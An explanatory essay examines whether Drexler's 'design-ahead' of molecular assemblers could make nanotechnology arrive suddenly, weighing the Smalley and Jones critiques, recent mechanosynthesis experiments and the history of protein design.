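# Design-ahead: whether technologies designed before they can be built arrive suddenly

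## What design-ahead is and why it might make a technology arrive suddenly

Design-ahead means using known science to design things that require tools that do not exist yet. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that a large stock of such designs could make a technology arrive unusually fast. He was writing about molecular nanotechnology, the manufacture of goods by machines that position molecules under programmed control. Writers on artificial intelligence have since made similar arguments about AI and about technologies that AI might design. The central dispute is whether a stock of finished designs makes a technology's arrival abrupt or only shortens one stage of a process that stays long for other reasons.

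Drexler set his scenario late in a development programme, when a molecular building machine he called an assembler is close to working. By then the programme has serious funding, engineers know roughly what assemblers will be able to do, and software for designing molecular systems is in common use. Engineers can therefore simulate designs before anyone can make them. They leave margins where the simulation is inexact and prepare alternative designs in case one fails, so many of the systems should work the first time someone builds them. The designs include better assemblers, which would do the building.

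Drexler thought competition would push companies and countries to plan what to make with assemblers before the machines existed. Design-ahead "seems sure to occur", he wrote, though he left open when it would start and how far it would go. He concluded that once assemblers worked, "years of quiet design progress may well erupt into hardware with unprecedented suddenness". He also thought that what people designed in advance, and how well, might decide whether they survived.

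### What an assembler would do

Ordinary manufacturing moves huge numbers of atoms at once. A machinist cuts metal, a chip maker projects patterns of light onto silicon, and a chemist mixes substances and lets the molecules collide. Because chemists cannot steer the collisions, they can seldom add a molecule at only one chosen spot on a large, irregular structure. An assembler would do this by holding the unfinished object and bringing a small reactive molecule against the chosen spot so that a bond formed. Following stored instructions, it would repeat this at one spot after another. *Some terms used in discussing nanotechnology and other anticipated technologies*, a glossary from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986, defines the assembler as a general-purpose device that guides chemical reactions by positioning molecules.

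Living cells already contain a more limited machine of this sort, the ribosome. It makes proteins by following instructions on a strand of RNA and adding amino acids to the end of a growing chain. Drexler's assembler would handle many more kinds of molecule and attach them anywhere on the object. It would also be made of tougher material than protein, which fails when dried, frozen or cooked. He expected such machines to make almost anything the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* explains the economic appeal of self-copying with the example of a potato, which is cheap despite its molecular complexity because it can make more potatoes.

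Assemblers matter for design-ahead because they would be general. An assembler would need only new instructions to make a new product, whereas a car factory has to retool for a new model. In a story in the Foresight Institute's *Working With Nanotechnology*, the Red Cross responds to an earthquake by sending specifications for emergency equipment, as software, to a workshop called Desert Rose. Within minutes the owner is checking the files before starting the build. Once such a general tool arrived, nearly everything already designed would become buildable at once.

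However, the Foresight Institute's glossary also defines a "limited assembler", which makes only certain products but makes them faster and more efficiently. If such machines came first, each could build only some of the existing designs.

Drexler later came to favour a desktop factory, about the size of a microwave oven, that would turn industrial chemicals into finished goods. According to a Foresight Institute history of his ideas, further analysis had shown that microscopic self-copying assemblers were far from the most efficient way to manufacture. The change makes little difference to the argument about designs, because the desktop factory would also be a general tool.

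### Why showing that something is possible does not give a date

Drexler called the analysis behind these claims exploratory engineering. It uses calculations from known physical law to show what future tools could build, without predicting when anyone will have them. Exploratory engineering can stop once the calculations show that some machine of a given kind would work, but design-ahead must also produce a design that somebody could build from.

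Drexler's model case is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian rocket theorist. By 1903, according to a review of Drexler's book *Radical Abundance* on the website Fourmilab, Tsiolkovsky had shown that a multistage rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit. He had no idea how to build the engines, the fuel tanks or the guidance system. The first satellite reached orbit in 1957. A reader of the 1903 calculation could not have worked out whether the wait would last ten years or a hundred, since the answer depended on money, wars and progress in other industries. (Drexler also drew on Leonardo da Vinci, who designed machines that needed better parts than anyone of his time could make.)

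In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle distinguish three senses of "buildable". In the broadest sense, a design violates no law of physics or chemistry and follows sound engineering practice, so people could build it if they had the right tools. In a stricter sense, they could build it with foreseeable extensions of present technology. In the narrowest sense, a laboratory or factory could build it today. Design-ahead concerns designs that are buildable in the broadest sense but not in the narrowest. Knowing that a design is buildable in the broadest sense does not tell us when it could be built.

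The Foresight Institute, summarising the principles in Drexler's book, accepts this limit. It is confident that commercially and militarily important technologies will develop up to the bounds set by physical law, but holds that nobody can confidently predict how, when or at what cost, because too many of the variables depend on human choices.

Advocates' dates are accordingly loose. Drexler wrote in 1986 that these developments would sweep the world "within ten to fifty years", or between 1996 and 2036. Freitas and Merkle reported that most estimates for developing an assembler ran from one to four decades, and that a minority of knowledgeable observers expected longer. They thought it might plausibly take one to two decades. Counted from their book, that range ended in 2024, and nobody has built an assembler. The Foresight Institute has offered $250,000 since 1996 to the first team to demonstrate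 a working nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device, and the prize was still unclaimed twenty years later. These delays are evidence against the timetables but much weaker evidence against feasibility, because a machine can be consistent with physics long before anyone builds it.

### The argument in numbered steps

Drexler gave his reasoning in a few paragraphs of prose. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows:

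1. Engineers can make sound designs before the tools to build them exist.
2. People will in fact make such designs, and many of them.
3. A general fabrication tool will arrive abruptly, or its gradual improvement will cross a threshold that many waiting designs share.
4. Building, testing and scaling up will then be quick.
5. Therefore many products will arrive in a burst.

For any product, let *T* be the date when tools become good enough to build it, *d* the time needed to design it, and *b* the time needed to build, test and scale it up. If designers wait for the tools, the product arrives at *T* + *d* + *b*. If they finish the design before *T*, it arrives at *T* + *b*, which is *d* sooner.

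Suppose three hypothetical products need two, five and ten years of design, then one year each to build and test, and a single tool can make all three. Without design-ahead, they arrive three, six and eleven years after the tool. With it, all three arrive after one year, which is the kind of burst Drexler described. If building and testing instead take one, four and nine years, the products arrive one, four and nine years after the tool, even with every design finished in advance. Without design-ahead they would have taken three, nine and nineteen years, so the designs save a lot of time but don't produce a burst. A burst requires *T* to fall at about the same date for many products and *b* to be short for most of them.

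Many designs could become buildable at the same time even if molecular assemblers improve gradually. Suppose molecular machines misplace fewer atoms every year, at a steady rate of improvement. If most of the waiting designs tolerate the same error rate, those designs all become buildable in the same year. In this argument, "threshold" means that shared requirement. If each design tolerates a different error rate, the same steady improvement makes them buildable a few at a time.

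Drexler's own account of how assemblers would be developed allows for a gradual release of designed-ahead products. He expected engineers to make protein machines first and then use them to build tougher ones, and he thought every step would bring immediate rewards. One early machine might only lay down carbon atoms to form diamond fibre, which aerospace companies would buy by the ton. Freitas and Merkle quote Merkle's comparison of the work to climbing a high mountain by way of base camps, where each camp is a system simple enough to make with existing methods and powerful enough to help make the next. Such a system could probably make other things too, so some of the products already designed would appear before assemblers did, and the burst of new products when assemblers arrived would be smaller.

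Designing ahead can also make the tool arrive sooner. Freitas and Merkle argue that a credible design for an assembler would shorten its development considerably, because engineers could plan backwards from it, through the intermediate machines it requires, to steps that a laboratory can take now. They add that failing to think systematically about things nobody can yet build is very likely to delay building them. This is a good reason to design ahead, but it supports an earlier arrival, not a more abrupt one. A published plan that lists the intermediate machines might even make progress towards the assembler easier to track.

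The premise that people will make the designs in advance has had a mixed record so far. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle could cite continued work on particular aspects of assemblers but no complete design, although they judged that a coordinated team could produce one in some years. "We could start today, but as yet, we have not," they wrote. In about 2016 the Foresight Institute still observed that few scientists or engineers take an interest in future products that present tools cannot make. Drexler's scenario could still hold, because it begins only when assemblers are imminent and a well-funded programme is behind them, and no programme has come that far. But the two reports suggest that competition will not produce a large stock of designs decades in advance, so if assemblers came earlier than most people expected, few designs might be ready for them.

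The soundness of the designs is also disputed. Chemistry World's *Viewing a bacterial flagellar motor in atomic detail* describes a rotary motor in *Salmonella* bacteria that is about 26 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across and has an axle, rings and a rotor much like those in motors engineers build. The article takes Drexler to imply that engineers can simply shrink ordinary mechanics to molecular size, and rejects this because the motor is exceptional among the cell's machines. If that objection is right, some designs that look finished would need new work once the tools arrived, and *d* would have to be added back to the sum.

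### Three meanings of "sudden"

Even if a burst of products does follow the tool, people could mean three different things by calling it sudden, and each requires its own evidence.

One meaning of sudden arrival is a discontinuity, a jump in a measured trend. Its size is usually measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, so it depends on that rate as much as on the new product. For example, Drexler expected diamond fibre to have over fifty times the strength of the same weight of aluminium. Suppose, unrealistically, that aluminium were the best material in use and that the best available strength for a given weight had been doubling every twenty years. A fiftyfold gain is about 5.6 doublings, so the fibre would be a jump of roughly 113 years. If strength had been doubling every two years, the jump would be about eleven years.

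Arriving suddenly can also mean having a fast takeoff, where takeoff is the time from a first working device to wide use and large effects on the world. Drexler later wrote that the change could be "swift indeed", without the centuries that industry took to rise or even the decades that the Internet's physical infrastructure took to spread. The economist Robin Hanson quotes this claim in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on the blog Overcoming Bias.

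The remaining meaning of "suddenly" is surprise, which differs between observers. Even without a discontinuity or a fast takeoff, a technology can surprise the public but not the people who work on it.

Many people first heard of 3D printers in the 2010s and took them for a new invention. The physicist Neil Gershenfeld, in Edge's *Digital Reality*, said that 3D printing "isn't a revolution; it's decades old". He estimated that a workshop like his might use a 3D printer perhaps 20 percent of the time, because other machines were faster or made better parts for the remaining work. Although 3D printers surprised the public, they took off slowly, and because they are slower than the cutting tools beside them, they have not caused a jump in the speed of manufacturing. Gershenfeld likened the excitement to hopes in the 1950s that the microwave oven would replace everything else in the kitchen,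 when in fact people who bought microwaves kept their stoves. A general fabrication tool might likewise be the best way to make some things and a poor way to make others.

Drexler's sentence about hardware mixes these meanings. "Erupt into hardware" describes a short interval between the tool and the first products. That is only the beginning of a takeoff, because a company can build a working device within a week and then spend years selling it. Whether the products were also a discontinuity would depend on how far they outdid existing goods on some measure, such as strength or cost. "Quiet" design progress suggests surprise, mainly for people who had not followed the work. The firms and governments with designs ready would be the least surprised. On Drexler's account, they would have made those designs because they could see a well-funded assembler programme nearing success.

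## Whether a design can be trusted before it can be built

A company gains little by designing products years before assemblers can build them if the products then fail. The argument therefore needs its first premise, that engineers can make sound designs before the tools exist. Drexler defended this premise by comparing what scientists and engineers have to show. A physicist who proposes a law of gravity claims that it holds exactly and everywhere, so one good measurement can refute it. An engineer claims only that a particular object will work well enough under particular conditions. The designer of a suspension bridge doesn't know the exact stress in a cable or the exact stress that would break it, but the bridge stands as long as the first stays below the second.

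Even a rough measurement can prove that one quantity is larger than another, though no measurement can prove that two are exactly equal. An engineer can therefore be confident in a design while being unsure of every number in it, if the safety margins are wider than the errors. Drexler added that an engineering result can remain valid after the theory behind it has been replaced. People who plan spaceflights still use Newton's theory of gravity, although Einstein's has replaced it, because Newton's is simpler and accurate enough. Drexler thought that the case for assemblers would likewise remain valid after refinements to quantum mechanics.

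He also pointed to the Voyager mission to Saturn. When its cameras existed only as designs, scientists could not predict what the pictures of the rings would show, but they did predict how good the pictures would be, because that calculation needed only well-tested optics.

Drexler left a margin for error when he estimated how fast an assembler system could copy itself. He put its parts at under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion. At a million atoms a second, the system would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. His atom count could be too low by a factor of six and the copying would still take no longer than that. But the margin covers only errors in the atom count. The calculation also assumes that the chemistry works and that the machine can put a million atoms a second in the right places.

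Drexler therefore wanted engineers to prepare alternative designs and try every design in simulation. Freitas and Merkle similarly recommend choosing a design with many workable variants close to it, so that a small mistake still produces a design that works. They also tell designers to state their assumptions and to avoid clever parts that solve too many problems at once.

### Leonardo's bearings and Leonardo's wings

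Drexler's test case was Leonardo da Vinci, who drew ball bearings about three hundred years before anyone put good ones to use. Leonardo also designed gears with cycloidal teeth, an improved tooth shape, nearly two centuries before anyone made them, and chain drives nearly three centuries before anyone built one. These machines moved slowly, so their success depended on geometry and leverage, which he understood. No workshop of his time could make parts that were hard and accurate enough, but he could work out how such parts would behave.

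His flying machines could not have worked as he described them. The science of aerodynamics did not yet exist, so he could not calculate the forces on a wing or the power and control an aircraft needs. He knew from birds that flight was possible, but not whether his own machine would fly.

Drexler argued that designers of molecular machines are in a better position than Leonardo was, even when he designed bearings. Physicists know the laws that govern ordinary matter. Atoms come ready-made and identical, so nobody has to learn to make them accurately. Living cells already contain working molecular machines.

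The cell is weaker evidence that designs for molecular machines will work than it looks, since Leonardo had the example of birds and still did not design a working aeroplane. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) points out that aeroplanes succeeded by working differently from birds, with engines for thrust and fixed wings for lift, and that machines built to flap are far less capable. The essay warns that molecular machines may have similar hidden limits. Knowing the basic laws is not always enough either. Physicists had the equations of fluid flow decades before the first aeroplane, but they were too hard to solve for a real wing, so the Wright brothers had to measure lift in a wind tunnel.

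Drexler also chose his examples knowing which of Leonardo's designs had worked. Someone who wanted to rely on the notebooks in 1500 would have had to tell the sound designs from the unsound ones without that knowledge. Drexler suggested that Leonardo probably had little confidence in his aircraft. If designers can usually recognise which of their designs rest on principles they understand, a stock of designs can be useful even if many of them fail.

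Drexler made a larger concession about manufacturing. Physicists in the mid-1950s could see that microcircuits were possible, but he thought that nobody could have foreseen how factories would make them, including the details of masks, etching, oxide growth and ion implantation. Fourmilab makes a similar point about a chip with a billion transistors. The laws of physics showed early on that such a chip would work if anyone could make it, but engineers still had to overcome a series of increasingly difficult and expensive obstacles.

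Drexler thought that assemblers, being general tools, would remove this difficulty. Designers would still need to know which chemical reactions the assembler could carry out reliably, since every product would have to be made using those reactions. Much of the technical dispute about assemblers is about how many such reactions there are.

### How reliability falls as parts multiply

Even when wide margins make each part likely to work, a machine may need thousands of parts to work together. Suppose a machine needs all *n* of its parts, each part has a probability *p* of working as designed, and the parts fail independently. The chance that the machine works when first built is then *p*ⁿ.

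| Chance that each part works | Chance that all 1,000 parts work | Chance that all 10,000 parts work |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99% | 90% |

The larger machine is more relevant here because Drexler allowed for as many as ten thousand moving parts in an advanced assembler. Simpler devices can work with much less reliable parts. MIT Technology Review describes a molecular arm with roughly 100 moving parts, and if each were 99.9% likely to work, the whole arm would work about nine times in ten.

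Developing several alternative designs raises the chance that at least one works. If three designs each have a 37% chance of working and fail independently, that chance is about 75%. But designs produced with the same simulation program can all fail because of the same error in it. If there is a 30% chance that the program contains an error that would ruin every design made with it, the chance of at least one success drops to about 52%, and even a hundred such designs could not raise it above 70%. Spare parts have the same weakness, because a copy of a badly designed part has the same flaw.

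Designers can reduce the risk of a shared error by checking their programs against things that laboratories can already make, as protein designers do. They can also repair a machine that fails at first, but the time this takes reduces the head start the design gave them.

### What *Nanosystems* calculated

Drexler's most detailed defence of his designs is *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis at MIT. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) works through chapters of the book, including those on how machines behave as they shrink, how the energy of molecules changes as their atoms move, and errors of position. According to Works in Progress, one of the book's designs is an electrostatic motor that would turn 48 billion times a minute. That speed is less strange than it sounds, because a tiny rotor puts much less strain on its material than a large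 one turning at the same rate.

In a 2003 letter introduced by Baum (2003) in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Drexler wrote that the book gives the physical basis for a desktop factory in which conveyors carry molecular parts and positioning devices join them into larger and larger pieces. If designers choose the reacting molecules well, he claimed, each device could carry out around a million reactions a second, as reliably as a computer switches between 0 and 1. The factory would have spare components to make up for broken ones.

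These results came from theory. In the same letter Drexler said building such a factory would take engineering in many stages, starting with molecules that assemble themselves in liquid. Someone would also have to design and analyse the complete system.

Freitas and Merkle list 14 details that Merkle thinks any serious assembler proposal should specify. They include the reactions at the tip, the power supply, the way raw materials reach the tip, and the barrier that keeps unwanted molecules out. Calculating that a motor would turn leaves most of these details unsettled. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed the field, understood Drexler to be less certain about the small mobile assemblers of his 1986 book than about his later proposals for atomically precise manufacturing.

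### Smalley's objections and the replies

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), he asked how soon Drexler's tiny robots would arrive and wrote that "the simple answer is never".

*Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics* (Finney, 2001), a mailing-list post, includes excerpts from Smalley's argument. A chemical bond depends on the position and identity of all the atoms near it, so Smalley argued that a robot inserting one new atom would also have to control all its neighbours, with a separate arm for each. Because the arms are made of atoms, they would not all fit into a space about a nanometre wide. He called this the fat fingers problem. His sticky fingers problem was that the atom being moved would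 bond to the arm carrying it, so the arm often could not release it in the right place.

Drexler replied in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours during a reaction without anything extra to hold them. He compared this to enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and to ribosomes, both of which do precise chemistry without a finger for every atom.

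Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said they need water and that nothing working in water could make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials modern technology depends on. Drexler answered that his factories would use machinery, not enzymes, to bring molecules together in the right position. The machinery would also prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules away. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or make something else.

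The Foresight Institute, which Drexler chaired at the time, defended him in *Is the Revolution Real?*. It cites a 1984 finding by Zaks and Klibanov that many enzymes function in organic solvents without water. Some enzymes can also act on molecules in a vapour. These findings refute Smalley's statement that known enzymes require water, but they do not show that an enzyme could build a silicon crystal.

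The defence also quotes Merkle on a reaction that he and a colleague had calculated from quantum mechanics. A tool carries a carbon atom to a diamond surface, where the atom bonds to a pair of surface atoms without an energy barrier. The tool then twists 90 degrees to break one of its bonds to the carbon and pulls away to break the other. If the calculation is right, the tool can let go of the atom, contrary to the sticky fingers argument.

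Smalley raised a more serious objection in his last letter. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one, because the atoms have to move along a particular path and a robot arm controls only a few of their movements. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way. Merkle's calculation added one reaction to the list. Drexler's advice to choose another product when a reaction fails assumes that plenty of others remain.

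If the machine could perform only a short list of reactions, it would be a limited assembler, and designers working ahead who had assumed a wider choice would have to start again.

### Jones on heat, surfaces and cells

The physicist Richard Jones, then at the University of Sheffield, objected less to the chemistry than to the idea of shrinking ordinary machines. Kurzweil Library's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) summarises the three main problems he raised. Molecules constantly jostle small parts (Brownian motion), and surfaces attract each other strongly at this scale. Tiny objects in a liquid also have low Reynolds numbers, meaning that drag overwhelms their momentum, so they cannot coast as a boat does.

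Low Reynolds numbers are a problem for machines that move through liquid, but much less of one for a dry factory. But when a reader of Jones's blog Soft Machines suggested a medical device with a water-free interior, Jones replied that the trouble would come at the boundary, where the device met body fluids. Proteins in these fluids stick to most surfaces, and he did not expect diamond-like surfaces to be an exception.

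Thermal motion is easier to quantify, and Drexler's bridge-cable reasoning applies to it well. A designer does not need to know the exact position of an arm's tip, as long as the tip rarely strays far enough to react at the wrong spot. If a spring of stiffness *s* holds the tip in place, the typical error in any one direction is √(*kT*/*s*), where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, the error is about 0.02 nanometres, roughly a tenth of the width of an atom.

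Suppose the nearest wrong spot is 0.25 nanometres away and the tip reacts there if it strays more than halfway. If the arm is as stiff as the designer estimated, this would happen about once in a billion attempts. If it is ten times less stiff, it would happen about once in twenty. A tenfold error in the stiffness estimate would therefore eliminate an enormous safety margin. Stiffness is also hard to achieve at this size. Works in Progress notes that even diamond, the usual choice of material, would be rubbery in parts a few atoms thick.

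One participant in the LessWrong discussion *the hard limits of hard nanotech* answered Jones by pointing out that probe microscopes have positioned tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. This shows that thermal motion is not an absolute barrier. But a large, rigid instrument holds a microscope's tip, while the arm that MIT Technology Review describes would be only about 100 nanometres long and would have to be stiff enough by itself.

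In an interview in Foresight Institute's *what kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, Jones accepted that biology shows advanced nanotechnology is possible. But cells do not work like scaled-down factories, so he thought they did not support the claim that mechanical engineering is the best way to achieve it. He had come to expect that applying mechanical engineering at the atomic scale would be far harder than many of Drexler's followers believed.

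In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* (Soft Machines, 2005), Jones complained that many critics thought the proposals too obviously flawed to be worth a serious rebuttal, while supporters often replied that *Nanosystems* had worked everything out. He set out six areas for supporters to investigate. In the Foresight Institute interview, he said he knew of little progress on them. Design software from the company Nanorex had helped with three, but that work seemed to have stopped around 2008.

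Freitas and Merkle's own project, the Nanofactory Collaboration, has kept a list of unsolved technical problems since 2001. The list now includes concerns raised by Jones and another physicist, Philip Moriarty. The project calls it "lengthy but almost certainly incomplete". If so, no one can yet say how much work remains on the designs that depend on solving these problems.

### Experiments with mechanically positioned chemistry

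Experiments have begun to test some of these claims. The recent ones come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. In an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope, a sharp metal tip moves over a surface, and the electric current between them reveals the atoms. The company's researchers reverse this arrangement by standing specially made molecules on one piece of silicon and bringing a second, flat piece close to them. Each molecule acts as a tip for viewing the flat silicon and as a tool for changing it. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, 2025) reports using such a molecule to remove hydrogen atoms repeatedly.

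Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, went on to add carbon. Their tool is a three-legged molecule with a germanium atom at its top, which holds a pair of carbon atoms, with an iodine atom as a protective cap. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon to create a reactive site. Then they removed the iodine cap, lined up the tool with the site and switched off the voltage, so that only mechanical movement drove the reaction. They closed the gap in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the tool and the silicon apart, the bond to the germanium broke and the carbon pair stayed on the silicon.

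This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team placed nine pairs in the shape of an X and also lengthened pairs already on the surface into chains of four carbon atoms. Making two such chains side by side takes four transfers, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time. If the steps are independent, all four succeed in a row about 70% of the time, and a hundred transfers at 93% each would all succeed about once in a thousand tries.

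The same tool did much worse on bare silicon. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that it left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%. In many other cases it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. Beforehand, the researchers had calculated the strengths of the two bonds, either of which could break when the tool pulls away, as 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts. These were too close for them to say with confidence which bond would break.

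The researchers then redesigned the tool to remove silicon on purpose. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which raised the calculated strength of the bond holding the carbon pair to 5.488 electronvolts, and they shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero, and in all 100 at 77 kelvin. The wider margin had the effect Drexler said it should, and the researchers had predicted the direction of the improvement. But they knew which weakness to correct because they had already built and used the earlier tool, and designers cannot learn this way from designs that can't yet be built.

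Even 163 successes without a failure are weak evidence about a machine that needs thousands of steps. By the statistical method that Blue and colleagues use, the true success rate could still be as low as about 98%. Showing 99.9% the same way would take roughly 3,800 successes in a row. The researchers can sometimes repair mistakes, and they removed one stray silicon atom with a further reaction. They use a fresh molecule for each carbon transfer and take an image after every small approach, so the work is much slower than a million reactions a second.

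Other reasons for caution are that the papers are preprints, their authors all work or have worked for a company that hopes to sell the technology, and Blue and colleagues have not published their underlying data. Also, all the reactions with carbon and silicon took place in a vacuum at very low temperatures, where thermal motion is much weaker than at room temperature.

The essay *Mechanosynthesis* argues that the company's results begin to settle the main question between Drexler and Smalley, which it sees as whether mechanical positioning can reliably control reactions outside the watery conditions of cells. For a few reactions, the answer now appears to be yes. The tool molecules have no extra fingers and work without water, and on prepared silicon they release their carbon more than nine times in ten. Smalley's prediction that the list of workable reactions would be very short has held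 up better. So far the company has shown that it can remove hydrogen and silicon, place pairs of carbon atoms, and extend them into short chains. A designer could use these results to plan a small pattern of carbon on silicon and estimate the odds of making it. A diamond gear would need many reactions that these experiments did not include, and for those the designer would still have to rely on calculation.

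## Protein design as a test

People have been designing and making proteins for about forty years, so proteins provide a much longer record than mechanically positioned carbon. Drexler also started with proteins. In *Molecular engineering* (1981), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences five years before *Engines of Creation*, he proposed designed proteins as the first step towards general-purpose molecular machines.

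A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape. The shape depends on the order of the amino acids and largely determines what the protein does. Drexler listed molecules in cells that already work as cables, motors, pumps and clamps. He argued that designers who could choose a protein's shape could make new parts of this sort and combine them into machines that hold reactive molecules in position. The parts would assemble themselves, because matching surfaces attract each other. Biochemists had already taken a ribosome apart into more than fifty pieces and watched it reassemble in a test tube.

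The means of making designed proteins also existed. Chemists could synthesise a gene and put it into bacteria, whose ribosomes would produce the corresponding protein. Drexler wrote in 1986 that biochemists could direct cells to build any protein they could design, but still did not know how to design a chain that would fold into the right shape. Their successes were mostly short chains of a few dozen amino acids. William Rastetter of Genentech suggested that enzymes designed from scratch might be ten or fifteen years away, perhaps less. Some people at the time called the whole field a "pipe-dream", according to *Protein engineering* (Ai, Arnold and colleagues, 2026), a status report by about eighty specialists.

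### Why designing a fold is easier than predicting one

In 1981, Drexler thought that chemists might be able to design new proteins even though they could not yet work out a natural protein's shape from its sequence, because he saw these as different problems. Natural selection preserves a protein if it folds reliably in the cell and lasts long enough to do its job, whether or not a chemist could predict its shape. Random mutations seldom make a fold more stable, and natural selection removes the harmful ones only when the protein starts to fail. Natural proteins therefore tend to be only slightly more stable in their working shape than in other shapes, so a small error in the calculation can pick the wrong one.

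A designer can instead look for a sequence whose intended shape is much more stable than the alternatives. They can place oily amino acids where the fold will bury them away from water, opposite charges where they will attract each other, and sulphur atoms where they will form a cross-link. This applies Drexler's argument about wide margins to folding.

Designers can also choose from about 10¹³⁰⁰ sequences for a chain of 1,000 amino acids. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, about 10⁶⁰⁰ would. Suitable sequences therefore probably exist, but a designer still has to find one. Drexler did not expect every attempt to work, but he wrote that "even a low success rate will lead to an accumulation of successful designs."

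By 1988 the biochemist William DeGrado and his colleagues had designed from scratch a small protein called alpha-4, made of four helices packed side by side. In a postscript that year, Drexler reported that the protein's stability was 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of similar size. Nobody could yet predict how natural proteins fold, so Drexler was right that design did not have to wait for prediction.

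### From helix bundles to generated proteins

Bundles of helices were a good place to start because their geometry is so regular that equations can generate nearly every possible arrangement, as *Recent advances in de novo protein design* explains. Other shapes needed a different method, which David Baker's group at the University of Washington used in 2003 to make the protein Top7. The designers first chose the lengths and directions of the helices and strands. A computer then pieced together a backbone from short fragments of known proteins and searched for amino acids that would fit it with the lowest energy. Nobody has found Top7's fold in nature, so its success showed that designers could do more than vary natural shapes.

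In 2015, *Design of symmetric TIM barrel proteins from first principles* described substantial progress with proteins of about 100 amino acids but called larger ones an open problem. Designers also adapted natural proteins to make a protein that binds to the influenza virus, an enzyme for a reaction that does not occur in living things, and hollow cages that assemble from two kinds of part.

The next big advance was AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that learned from databases of known proteins to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. The company openly released the second version, AlphaFold2, in 2021. Ai and colleagues report that it led to a fivefold rise in high-quality predictions, compared with two years earlier, in CAPRI, a contest in predicting how proteins fit together. In their view, learning from large databases bypassed the folding problem as chemists had understood it,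 rather than solving it. That problem was to calculate all the physical forces and the path a chain follows as it folds.

Designers soon began using AlphaFold to check their work, discarding any sequence for which it predicted a different shape from the one they wanted. Two other programs automated the earlier steps. RFdiffusion learned to remove random noise added to the structures of known proteins, so it can turn pure noise into a new backbone, shaped if necessary to fit a chosen target. ProteinMPNN then proposes sequences likely to fold into that backbone. *De novo protein design* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the combination of all three as the usual method today.

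So although design began without accurate prediction, it became much more reliable with it.

### How often designs work in the laboratory

Success rates depend heavily on what counts as success. *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* pooled 614 designs from 11 studies. A design passed if cells produced the protein, it dissolved, its molecules stayed separate, and it had the intended pattern of helices and strands. By this standard, 269 designs (44%) worked. The rate was 88% for one study's curved sheets but only 21% for another's barrels. Most failed proteins either did not dissolve or clumped together. The standard is modest, because a protein could pass with some atoms in the wrong places and without doing anything useful.

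Binders, which have to attach to a chosen target, are harder to design. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* (2026) puts the success rate of the older methods below 1%, and for some targets below 0.01%. Researchers made up for this by testing many designs. In a 2023 study, *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, they computed about two million designs for each target and selected about 20,000 for testing. They ordered synthetic genes for about 80,000 designs in all, put the genes into yeast cells that displayed the proteins on their surfaces, and picked out the cells that stuck to the target.

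Newer programs need far fewer attempts. *BoltzGen* (2025) reports tests of one such program on nine targets, chosen because they were unlike any protein whose structure was known with another molecule bound to it. The researchers tested at most 15 designs against each target, and for six of the nine, at least one design bound tightly, at nanomolar concentrations. The success rate was the same for nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and for other designed proteins.

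That figure is the share of targets for which at least one design worked, and the share of designs that worked may be much lower. If every target were equally difficult and received 15 designs, a success rate of about 7% per design would produce it. With a 1% success rate, the same number of tests would find a binder for only about one target in seven. The improvement is therefore large, although nine targets is a small sample and some of the project's results were still confidential when the researchers reported it. They also used a looser standard in another test, in which 7 of 29 short chains bound to a protein called RagC. The best bound at 3.5 micromolar, thousands of times more weakly than a one-nanomolar binder.

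Enzymes are even harder to design, because they must hold molecules in the precise arrangement that lets a reaction happen. Researchers designed the first ones by computer in the early 2000s, not much later than Rastetter had suggested. But Ai and colleagues find that even the best recent designs are less efficient than natural enzymes. They are also generally less active than enzymes improved by extensive directed evolution, in which researchers make many variants, keep the best and repeat.

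### Whether finished designs waited for tools

Protein designers have had little opportunity to accumulate designs that nobody could build, because the ribosome is already a general fabrication tool for proteins. It needs only new genetic instructions to make a new product. Works in Progress reports that human ribosomes add about two amino acids a second, while a tabletop machine takes two and a half minutes to add one. The tool's arrival date, *T*, had already passed when people began designing proteins, so each new protein had to wait for someone to design it.

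Many computed designs were never made, including most of the two million for each target in the 2023 study. But the researchers had filtered these out, and could have made any of them.

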